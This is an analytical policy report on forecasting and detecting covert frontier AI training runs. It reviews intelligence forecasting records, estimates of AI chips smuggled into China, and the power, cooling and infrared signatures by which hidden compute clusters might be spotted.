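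An estimate can be right about a country's intentions and still miss a secret facility. In 1978 Argentina began work on a hidden uranium-enrichment plant, and only about a dozen people in the country knew of the whole project. British analysts did not know about the plant in 1979 and 1980, but Bollfrass rates their assessments as accurate sketches of what Argentina intended. An inspector looking for a hidden AI cluster would count an assessment that missed the facility as a failure.

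### Forecasts with numbers attached

Canadian intelligence provides a cleaner test because the analysts themselves recorded numerical probabilities in internal versions of their reports. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. Independent experts determined the outcomes. Of the forecasts, 94% were on the right side of 50%, and the average Brier score was 0.074. Giving every event the average probability would have scored 0.240.

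These forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. The Canadian analysts were too cautious, since likely events happened more often than they forecast and unlikely ones less often. Mandel and Barnes found that replacing 75% with 90%, 90% with 100%, and so on would have cut the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.6.

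The analysts could not have done this well by always predicting that an event would not happen, because a baseline score of 0.240 means that about 40% or 60% of the events occurred. But Mandel and Barnes also counted a correct prediction of no change as an event that occurred, so many of the questions might still have been easy. They had experts rate the difficulty of each forecast, and the analysts were still good at the harder ones. Given one event that happened and one that did not, the analysts would have assigned the higher probability to the one that happened about 91% of the time for harder forecasts and 97% for easier ones.

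The same researchers later scored about 2,000 forecasts that analysts had expressed in words. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports very good calibration and discrimination again, and finds no support for the idea that the topics were generally easy.

Officials do worse when they answer on their own. In Friedman's study, about 2,000 national security officials made more than 60,000 assessments and were strongly overconfident. Managers and often other experts reviewed the Canadian reports, and the analysts who wrote them expected to defend them. Mandel and Barnes think this accountability encouraged caution, which may explain why their results differ so much from Friedman's.

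Training also seems to help. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* reports that two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Tetlock (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. Training in probabilistic reasoning and working in teams were among the main predictors of accuracy. A government could therefore probably make its forecasters of covert AI projects more accurate, provided they learn the answers to their questions soon enough to improve.

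### Why other counts look worse

Other researchers describe a much poorer record. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed forecasts by intelligence agencies and independent experts since the start of the Cold War and found persistent errors, mostly from expecting too much proliferation. The independent experts were more pessimistic than the agencies. *Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper, describes an uneven American record that overestimated some nuclear programmes and underestimated others. According to Bollfrass, Montgomery and Mount (2014) found a trend towards overestimates, with some underestimates.

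Montgomery had earlier examined American analyses of 16 countries thought to have pursued nuclear weapons. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that the United States had overestimated nine of them. Montgomery blames many of the errors on existing policy, which he thinks distorts analysts' conclusions. For example, American warnings about North Korea became more alarming in the early 2000s as relations got worse. He mainly recommends keeping intelligence work separate from policymaking.

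These findings partly differ from Miller's because the researchers counted different things. Montgomery looked only at suspected nuclear programmes, so he had no easy cases like Denmark to raise the average. He also judged how far the programmes had got, whereas Miller judged what governments wanted. Agencies that infer intentions from capabilities will tend to predict too many bombs, because many countries could build one and few do.

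Bollfrass, however, reports that underestimates have been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Miller's percentages suggest how both descriptions could be partly right. In 1957 and 1958 the American agencies wrongly predicted proliferation 18 times and wrongly ruled it out four times. From 1960 to 1966 they wrongly predicted it eight times and wrongly ruled it out 13 times. The later ratio is still far below ten to one, so some of the disagreement remains.

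### From whether to when

The good scores are mostly for predicting whether a state wants or will build a weapon, while forecasting covert AI training also requires predicting when it will happen. The agencies Miller studied usually had a ten-year window. When they gave a shorter one, they were about 34 percentage points less likely to be right, after he allowed for the period and the type of country. That estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 56 points. Subtracting 34 points from the 87% average for the 1960s leaves about 53%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

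A ten-year window would also be useless for frontier AI. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would be almost ten million times larger after ten years. The Canadian forecasts extended only about a year ahead. Neither set shows how well analysts can predict the year of an event that is three or five years away.

American estimates of India's capabilities are not encouraging on this point. In October 1964 the agencies thought India could have about a dozen bombs by 1970. India did not have an arsenal of that size for another two decades, although in the same estimate the agencies correctly expected that it would not rush.

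These studies are therefore more useful for estimating whether a covert AI project exists than when it will finish. Bollfrass found that agencies were less accurate about nuclear programmes that relied heavily on imports, although one might expect foreign purchases to leave a trail. Advanced chips come from far fewer suppliers than nuclear equipment did, so they may be easier to track, but his finding is a reason not to assume so. He also found that stricter inspections tended to improve estimates, which suggests that an AI agreement that included inspections would make forecasts more reliable too.

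Forecasters also need feedback before the world changes too much for it to be useful. The agencies Miller studied learned over several years, while bomb-making technology changed slowly compared with AI chips. Longer forecasts take decades to check. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues analysed expert predictions from 1988 and 1997 in 2022 and 2023. If an AI forecaster had to wait that long, the feedback would be about chips that were no longer in use.

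### A scored record for AI compute

The forecast "A covert actor could reach 10^26 FLOP by 2029" is too vague to score. To make it usable, a forecaster could, for example, assign a 15% chance that a named state will finish a training run of at least 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2029, using computing capacity it has concealed. The forecaster would also need to specify who will judge the outcome and how long they should wait for evidence, perhaps until 2034.

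One such forecast would be little evidence of the forecaster's accuracy. Checking, to within ten percentage points, whether events she puts at 70% happen about 70% of the time would take about 80 independent forecasts at that probability. Asking the same question about five states every year would not produce that many independent forecasts quickly, because the answers would depend on the same export controls and smuggling routes.

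Undiscovered projects would also distort the score. Suppose a calibrated forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of 100 possible covert runs, and 20 of them take place. If investigators find only ten, she will seem to have exaggerated the danger. If she then lowers her forecasts to match the record, she will give a 10% chance to events that happen 20% of the time. This was less of a problem for Miller because historians could later reconstruct most nuclear programmes. When he replaced one published list of nuclear pursuits with another, the share of correct judgements fell only to about 75%.

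Forecasters could get faster feedback from questions with public answers, such as the size of the largest disclosed training run next year or Epoch AI's next estimate of chips smuggled to China. Platforms such as Metaculus, which collect predictions from the public and score them, could run these questions. Good scores would be evidence that someone can forecast supply and engineering, but little evidence that they can tell whether a government has a secret project. It is unclear whether any platform has enough resolved questions about large training runs to measure calibration, and forecasters could not build a useful record on covert runs until investigators had uncovered some.

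## How many chips are unaccounted for

China is the best test of whether counting chips can bound the date, because several groups have estimated how many chips it has obtained illicitly. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100 equivalents were smuggled through 2025 (90% interval 290,000 to 1.6 million). That is about 3% of the world's stock at that time, or roughly what xAI had.

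Public allegations cover nearly 300,000 H100 equivalents. The rest of Epoch's median estimate is smuggling that no journalist or prosecutor has described, so the estimate depends heavily on how Epoch corrected for unreported cases.

### Counting at both ends of the trade

A smuggled chip has to leave a legal supply chain and then reach a buyer in China. Epoch AI therefore made two estimates of the total smuggled, one from evidence of diversion outside China and one from the resale market inside it.

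The diversion estimate starts from indictments and investigative reporting in 2024 and 2025. The cases total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e, and two of them account for 252,000 H100e. In the larger case, US prosecutors allege that people at Supermicro, an American server maker, diverted $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware (about 141,000 H100e) through a front company. In the other, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of Megaspeed's sites listed only about 86,000. The missing 50,000 are mostly newer models and amount to 111,000 H100e.

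Epoch discounts both cases. The Supermicro indictment explicitly states only that $510 million of servers reached China but suggests that at least half of the total did, so Epoch uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion. For Megaspeed, the range is from none of the missing chips to all of them. Epoch then subtracts about a fifth for inaccurate reporting and divides the remainder by the share of smuggling it assumes investigators have detected. This gives a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

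The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch assumed 38 to 150 dealers, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The midpoints of those ranges on a log scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips, or 120,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports. Epoch's median estimate is that dealers handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000. Through 2025, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

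A simulation then combined the two estimates. It repeatedly drew a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculated both totals and took a weighted average, with more weight on the diversion estimate because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is still closer to the resale figure. Both distributions have a long tail of very high values, and Epoch acknowledges that averaging draws from them raises the median.

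Averaging the two methods also narrows the interval, because a high draw from one is often offset by a lower draw from the other. This is justified if the methods' errors are independent. An analyst who thought one method was right but couldn't tell which would instead draw sometimes from one and sometimes from the other, and her 90% interval would start between 180,000 and 230,000 and end between 1.6 and 2.3 million. The two methods probably share some errors. The Financial Times repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers when it reported on the resale market in mid-2025, and some of that hardware may also be in the indictment. Averaging treats this related evidence as independent, though it does not count the servers twice.

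### The correction for undetected smuggling

Epoch AI assumes that investigators have detected 10 to 80% of diversion, with a median of 25%. (A note in the same report gives the range as 10 to 60%.) A rough estimate is that about 153,000 H100e from the known cases probably reached China. This estimate adds the midpoints of the Supermicro and Megaspeed ranges to the smaller cases, then subtracts a fifth. The table divides that number by different detection rates to show how much the total depends on the rate. The last column shows how many schemes the size of Supermicro's, also reduced by a fifth, would account for the undetected chips.

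| Share detected | Total smuggled, H100e | Undetected schemes of Supermicro's size |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million | 16 |
| 25% | 610,000 | 5 |
| 33% | 460,000 | 4 |
| 60% | 260,000 | 1 |
| 80% | 190,000 | Less than half of one |

The top and bottom rows nearly reproduce the diversion interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the uncertainty about diversion therefore comes from a single assumption, so further work on the known cases would do little to reduce it.

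The assumption rests on little evidence. Epoch drew on detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud. It considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat chip smuggler can also uncover earlier shipments. But the model needs the share of computing power detected, which could be quite different from the share of cases detected. If investigators notice large schemes more easily than small ones, they may have found well over 25% of the chips. On the other hand, cases take a long time to surface, so much of what smugglers moved in 2025 may still be discovered.

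A single case can greatly change any estimate of this kind. Prosecutors announced the Supermicro case only in March 2026, and without it the alleged total would be 141,000 H100e, half the present figure. At a 25% detection rate, roughly five more schemes of that size, or many smaller ones, would be undetected. Small schemes are plausible, since American newspapers found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China in 2024.

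If none of Megaspeed's missing chips went to China, the estimate in the 25% row would fall from 610,000 to about 435,000. The company denies wrongdoing, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Sought Taipei's Help Over Employee's Chip Smuggling Case*, and The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas* reported in December 2026 that the investigation might end without charges.

Epoch calls it "almost certain" that the true total exceeds 300,000. That is slightly too strong, because Epoch's combined interval leaves a 5% chance that the total is below 290,000, and its diversion estimate leaves a 5% chance that it is below 180,000.

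### Why the other smuggling estimates differ

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first detailed estimate. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. The paper modelled two kinds of smuggler: shell companies that re-export small volumes, and cloud companies that buy large volumes and pass some of them on.

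*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, later extended this to 2025 by adding its own simulation for that year, with a median of 312,000 H100e, to the CNAS median for 2024. The total is 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of about 190,000 to 1.35 million. The 2025 median had been 240,000 until the Supermicro news led ChinaTalk's analyst to raise the lower bound.

Epoch's median estimate is almost 50% higher than ChinaTalk's, but its count of physical chips is only about 23% higher, at 466,000 against 378,000. Much of the gap therefore comes from different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch assumes that about half the chips smuggled in 2025 were Nvidia's newer B200s or B300s, and a B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of older chips. ChinaTalk also counted all 140,000 chips in the CNAS estimate for 2024 as H100-class, but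 in the CNAS model, about a third were older A100s. Epoch converts the same estimate to only 103,000 H100e.

The three medians are not independent, so their closeness is weaker confirmation than it appears. ChinaTalk's total includes the CNAS figure, and Epoch says the CNAS model strongly inspired its own resale estimate. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

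### China's total

ChinaTalk also estimated all the computing power available to China, by adding up four routes:

| Route | Median, H100e | Range | Where the chips are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | China |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 190,000–1.35 million | China |
| Chinese chip companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | China |
| Rented through the cloud | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Mostly South-East Asia |
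| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

ChinaTalk describes the total's range as a 90% interval, but its lower and upper ends are the sums of the four estimates' lower and upper ends. The true total would be near either end only if all four estimates were badly wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the 90% interval would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million.

Epoch's total is about a million lower than ChinaTalk's because it leaves out rented chips. Epoch estimates that the alleged 300,000 H100e equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, which implies 1.1 or 1.2 million H100e from those sources. Adding 660,000 smuggled H100e gives about 1.8 million in China, the same as the sum of ChinaTalk's first three rows. The two figures agree partly by luck, since ChinaTalk counts fewer smuggled chips and more domestic ones, and partly because ChinaTalk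 took many of its sales figures from Epoch.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that about 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in China, including chips made there. If that share also held at the end of 2025, when the world had computing power equivalent to about 20 million H100s, China would have had the equivalent of about 2 million. In a speech cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, a Chinese official put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. That equals about 1.6 million H100s if the official meant 16-bit arithmetic, but only 0.8 million if he or she meant 8-bit.

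ChinaTalk's own cross-check is weaker than it looks because it depends heavily on one assumption. A companion article worked backwards from the computing power that Chinese companies need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. The two analysts compared notes only after finishing. But the second estimate assumes that 20% of China's chips are working at any given moment, within a plausible range of 10 to 30%, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. If the effect were that large across the whole range, moving to either end would shift the total by nearly 1.9 million.

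China's total chip stock is better established than the smuggled share. Several partly overlapping methods give a total of around 1.6 to 2 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025, but the smuggled part could plausibly be anywhere from about 200,000 to more than 1.5 million.

### Chips bought legally

ChinaTalk is most confident about legal purchases, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Sales are also recorded fairly promptly. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, vendors book revenue when they deliver hardware to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so chips may be counted weeks or months before they are used.

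Converting chip counts into H100e hides some differences between the chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with export rules, but they amount to only 224,000 H100e. The H20 has little computing power for its generation but has fast memory, which suits it to running finished models. The conversion therefore understates the H20's value for serving users, though not for training.

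Sales records can also list the wrong customer. TSMC made nearly three million compute dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations, for the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party reports that Sophgo diverted them to Huawei, which was under US sanctions. Outside researchers discovered this in October 2024 when they found TSMC silicon inside a Huawei chip.

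Legal sales may since have become the fastest-growing route. In January 2026 the United States began reviewing licence applications for Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming denial. It approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to licensing data described in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so if all the approved chips were H200s and all arrived, they would add about 900,000 H100e, nearly twice China's total legal purchases up to 2025.

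Approved chips may not have been delivered, because China's government also has to allow the purchases. Reports cited by the House Select Committee suggested that it had cleared more than 400,000 chips. The licensing data became public only in November 2026, about six months after the period they cover.

### Traces of smuggling

Smuggling leaves traces in customs records, online listings, purchasing contracts and court cases, but none of these directly gives the total number of smuggled chips. Customs records come closest because they cover a whole border. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling restricted chips is legal inside China, which may be why importers there declare servers that exporters hide from Malaysian customs.

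At the price implied by the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 180,000 H100e, or a little over a quarter of the 660,000. Adding it to the known cases could count some hardware twice, since Megaspeed had data centres in Malaysia. Two countries' trade figures can also differ because they treat goods in transit differently.

Other customs data are harder to interpret. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366 percent chip shipment surge to Malaysia* reported that Taiwan exported almost $1.9 billion of computers to Malaysia in March 2025, 366% more than a year earlier. The servers could have been passing through to China, but Malaysia was also building data centres. Hong Kong's chip trade has also grown rapidly, but The Next Web (2026) notes that the records do not include the chip models.

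CNAS researchers estimated dealers' stock from online listings. They searched three Chinese marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They called the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers may advertise chips they don't have but could get if a customer ordered them, and two dealers may advertise the same server. The listings also leave out chips that buyers import for themselves.

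Purchasing contracts identify the final user, which the other traces rarely do. C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, examined Chinese contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026. Its *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*, published in July 2026, found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. The examples include four A100s for a communications platform at a state-owned institute. A fuller report in September, C4ADS (2026), added 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total, which would be about 750 H100e at the Supermicro price.

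These numbers are consistent with an estimate of 660,000, because C4ADS counted only chips named in the documents and says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume. They also show that some restricted chips end up in very small lots.

Court cases provide the most reliable chip counts, but only after long delays. Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations* reports that the US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for records in May 2025 and inspected the company in June. The government did not confirm a criminal investigation until November 2026, more than two years after it became suspicious. By then, any diverted chips could have completed several 100-day training runs.

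Most cases that have emerged since Epoch's report are small by comparison. Prosecutors in Taiwan accuse a network of smuggling 74 servers to China and trying to send another 56, which the coast guard seized in May 2026. At the usual eight chips per server, the 74 servers contained about 600 chips. Epoch is unsure how much smuggling to expect in 2026, because investigators have disrupted several large operations and legal chips have become easier to buy.

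### Chips made in China

Outsiders can estimate Chinese chip production from the number of silicon wafers that factories process, the share of dies that work (the yield) and the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Estimates based on wafers alone are far too high. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* puts the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026. If SMIC used all of it for Huawei's Ascend AI chips, it could make tens of millions of dies a year. The Ascend 910C contains two dies and counts as about 0.77 H100e, so even 10 million dies would provide 3.8 million H100e.

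The memory supply sets a much lower ceiling. According to a forecast cited by the House Select Committee, China will itself produce enough high-bandwidth memory in 2026 for about 275,000 Ascend 910Cs, or roughly 210,000 H100e, which is one-eighteenth of the figure from wafers. Huawei can add foreign memory from stockpiles and smuggling, but Epoch AI still considers memory the binding constraint and expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) similarly estimates China's total output in 2026 at 1 to 2% of American production.

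Yield is harder to observe because factories keep it secret. The committee's report cites yields of 5 to 20% for Ascend chips, compared with 60 to 80% for Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The Ascend range alone can change a production estimate fourfold.

Estimates of past output also conflict. US officials thought Huawei could make no more than about 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, counts 1.25 million Ascend chips since early 2024. The dies TSMC made for Sophgo may explain much of the difference. The chips ChinaTalk counts would have needed about 1.9 million dies, fewer than the nearly three million TSMC supplied. The House Select Committee also reports that every known teardown of a Huawei AI chip has found stockpiled foreign components.

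If so, a large part of China's "domestic" stock came from one foreign delivery that it can't easily repeat. A forecaster who extended Huawei's growth in 2024 and 2025 would overestimate the number of chips in the following years, unless SMIC and China's memory makers filled the gap. Analysts made the opposite mistake with Soviet uranium when they assumed that a scarce input would stay scarce. The memory ceiling could fail as the uranium estimate did if a Chinese supplier improved faster than foreigners could see.

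### Chips rented abroad

The largest and least certain part of ChinaTalk's total is about a million H100e that Chinese companies use remotely. The estimate draws on reported data-centre projects and tender documents, and adds a multiplier for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud companies what share of their computing power serves Chinese firms, and none would say. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100e sold through 2025 are commercially available to rent. ChinaTalk's figure would be about 11% of those 9 million.

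Even a perfect count of unaccounted-for chips would not give an upper limit on a covert actor's computing power, because the actor could rent chips through a front company. Epoch AI's ownership data assign rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so subtracting every chip with a known owner also subtracts any that the actor is renting.

Chinese companies could probably use these chips for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts it because of delays in sending data over long distances. Such delays make it hard to split one run between distant sites, but a company can start a run in a Malaysian data centre from anywhere. The House Select Committee cites reports that Alibaba trains its models in South-East Asia and that ByteDance was deploying about 36,000 B200s in Malaysia through a cloud company. At 2.5 H100e each, those B200s could do about 3×10^26 FLOP in 100 days.

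Since November 2026, American rules have required exporters to get a licence to supply chips to any data centre that will give Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this limit to about 750 H100s. The limit also covers linked data centres. Data centres must investigate who owns and controls their customers, and those that already serve Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence. A customer renting 750 H100s could do about 2.6×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is well short of even the EU's threshold.

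The rule also requires licences for chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts American-headquartered companies that report their shipments, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Licence applications and shipment reports should eventually give the US government a much better count of rented chips, though outsiders may never see it. The remote-access requirement exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for users, which leaves a gap because an inspector may find it hard to tell what a chip is doing at a given moment.

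The rule could also make the figures misleading. If a Malaysian data centre kept serving a Chinese customer without the required licence, its chips would be reclassified from legal to illegal, and reported violations would rise even though China had gained no computing power.

### Smuggled, missing and hidden

The figure of 660,000 H100e is an estimate of illegally acquired chips. It can be very different from the number of chips whose location is unknown or the amount of computing power available to a secret project, though reports often treat it as one of these.

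Many smuggled chips have ordinary owners. One dealer sold 2,400 H100s to a Chinese maker of electrical appliances, an order so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the installation. Other smuggled chips went to universities, and US officials think some are at the AI company DeepSeek, though what hardware it has is disputed. Many other chips have no recorded location even though they were bought legally. Epoch AI's ownership data have a large "Other" category, which includes smaller cloud companies that have broken no rule but haven't published where their chips are.

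The size of the "Other" category depends on bookkeeping. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips properly, which had inflated "Other" by around 1 million H100e, as much as the entire stock that Koopmanschap and Barten think would remain unaccounted for after further tracing. Mistakes in dividing Nvidia's sales among its customers directly affect the remainder. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* gives an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million H100e for Google's own TPU chips, but a mistake there would not affect the remainder, because it would change the world total and the traced part by the same amount.

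A covert frontier cluster also requires someone to bring the chips together. The 29,000 H100s needed for a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP are 4.4% of the median smuggled stock, and matching Grok 4's training compute would take 22% of it. But reporters have described much smaller purchases. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The appliance maker's 2,400 H100s could do about 8×10^24 FLOP in 100 days, while the entire median stock of 660,000 H100e working together could do 2.3×10^27.

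Those two figures differ by a factor of about 275, whereas the ends of Epoch's interval differ by a factor of 5.5. The number of chips one actor controls matters far more for forecasting a covert run than the total number smuggled. The evidence on whether smuggled chips are concentrated or dispersed is weak, because a large buyer could have placed many small orders through different dealers, and nobody has published where most of the alleged Supermicro servers ended up.

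A Chinese government project would not need smuggled chips. The state could use Huawei's chips, legally imported H200s or computing power that it ordered private companies to hand over. By ChinaTalk's figures, China had legally bought or made about 1.4 million H100e by the end of 2025, twice the median estimate for smuggling, though most of those chips will have been in commercial use. A covert project could therefore have more computing power than the smuggled total, and that total is not good evidence that such a project exists.

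The smuggled stock is also becoming a smaller part of the world's supply. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the world's stock grew at the same rate and smuggling stopped, the 660,000 would fall from 3% of the total at the end of 2025 to a little over 1% a year later. They could still support as large a training run, but it would be further from the frontier.

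Finding out whether anyone has gathered enough chips for such a run requires data on individual clusters. The Federal Reserve (2026) used Epoch's data to compare verified Chinese systems with those elsewhere, and warned that the Chinese figures were lower bounds because coverage is limited and the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. A Chinese cluster missing from those data could be secret or an ordinary commercial site that nobody has recorded.

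## Whether a hidden cluster can be seen

A covert actor with enough chips for a large training run has to house, power and cool them, and outsiders may notice the building, its electricity use or its staff. Chip counts give a total for a whole country, but these signs point to a particular place that spies or inspectors can examine. How useful the signs are depends mostly on the size of the cluster.

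### The power behind a training run

An H100 draws about 1.3 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts (MW), and the 29,000 that could do 10^26 FLOP in 100 days draw about 38 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten use a round 1 kilowatt per chip, which would put the smaller cluster at 29 MW. xAI's Colossus site in Memphis has 200,000 chips and a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. That is 1.5 kilowatts per chip, which would put the smaller cluster at about 43 MW.

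A steady load of 38 MW is noticeable on an electricity grid but not unusual for industry. American energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten also list smelters, chip factories, paper mills and chemical plants among the sites with large, continuous loads. A 2023 estimate they cite put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide (a 70% interval). That estimate was probably too low because it missed many corporate and Chinese sites. An analyst who knew only that a building drew 38 MW around the clock would have hundreds of candidates.

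The power a cluster needs depends heavily on the actor's choices. About 7,000 H100s running for nine months at 60% utilisation could do the same 10^26 FLOP while drawing only 9 MW. Less efficient chips increase the power needed. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000 H100e and 170 MW of power for its computers alone. That is 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, so a cluster of 29,000 H100e built from the same chips would need about 61 MW before cooling. A state that must rely on its own chips will probably be easier to detect than one that smuggles in foreign ones.

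### A fixed threshold gets harder to see

Newer chips do more arithmetic with the same electricity. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is growth of about 3.3-fold and 2.3-fold a year, so computing capacity per watt at the largest sites has grown about 1.4-fold a year. The table applies that rate, and a faster one of 1.6-fold, to a 100-day run of 10^26 FLOP.

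| Years of efficiency gains after the H100 | Power at 1.4× a year | Power at 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38 MW | 38 MW |
| 2 | 19 MW | 15 MW |
| 4 | 10 MW | 6 MW |
| 6 | 5 MW | 2.3 MW |
| 8 | 2.6 MW | 0.9 MW |

The H100 was already on sale in 2023, so an actor with the newest chips in 2027 would fall near the four-year row. An actor that depends on smugglers or domestic factories may be several years behind, and its cluster will stay visible for longer.

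Matching frontier training scale becomes harder to hide over time, because the compute used in the largest runs grows faster than chips' energy efficiency. Reproducing Grok 4's training compute in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, drawing about 190 MW. If frontier compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency 1.4-fold to 1.6-fold, a frontier run of the same length would need 3.1 to 3.6 times as much power each year, or roughly 600 to 700 MW after one year. A covert actor who only wanted to pass 10^26 FLOP could wait for better chips and use a smaller building.

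### What gives a site away

Analysts can look for many signs of a large cluster, and all of them have innocent explanations.

| Sign | When it appears | Innocent explanation | When it stops helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land clearing and construction | 1 to 3.6 years before operation | Factory, warehouse or commercial data centre | If the chips go into an existing building |
| Outdoor cooling equipment | Late in construction | Commercial data centre; at smaller sizes, a hospital or hotel | Below about 10 MW |
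| Heat in infrared images | Once the chips are running | Any energy-intensive plant | When the heat is no greater than the neighbours' |
| Substation and steady grid load | Substation late in construction, load once running | Cryptocurrency mine, smelter, paper mill | Below about 10 MW, and sooner with private generation |
| On-site turbines | Shortly before operation | A slow grid connection | If the ordinary grid can supply the site |
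| Orders for transformers and chillers | Before installation | Any large industrial building | When the order is the size of a hospital's |
| Specialists changing jobs | Before and during the project | Ordinary recruitment | If the team is small or highly automated |
| Informants | At any time | Rumour or a grudge | If very few people know |

Cooling equipment is the best studied of these, and Koopmanschap and Barten describe how it changes with cluster size. A cluster of 10,000 H100e fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but gives off some 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are unusual for a building that small. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A cluster of 1,000 H100e can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and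 supermarkets. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container, and its condensers look like ordinary air conditioning.

The evidence for a limit of 10 MW is thin. It comes mainly from Joshua Clymer, who built an image classifier that found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. The hit rate also doesn't show how many factories the classifier would flag by mistake. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that a single study cannot establish the smallest site anyone could detect, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than open researchers.

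Some larger sites also show few outward signs of what they contain. Epoch AI's *Methodology* notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

Infrared images could help detect a cluster whose equipment is out of sight, because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) calls infrared particularly promising because heat is hard to mask, although it accepts that an owner could try. Baker and colleagues count infrared only as a supplement to other methods. A warm roof confirms that something inside is using power, but doesn't show whether it is an AI cluster or, for example, a bank's servers.

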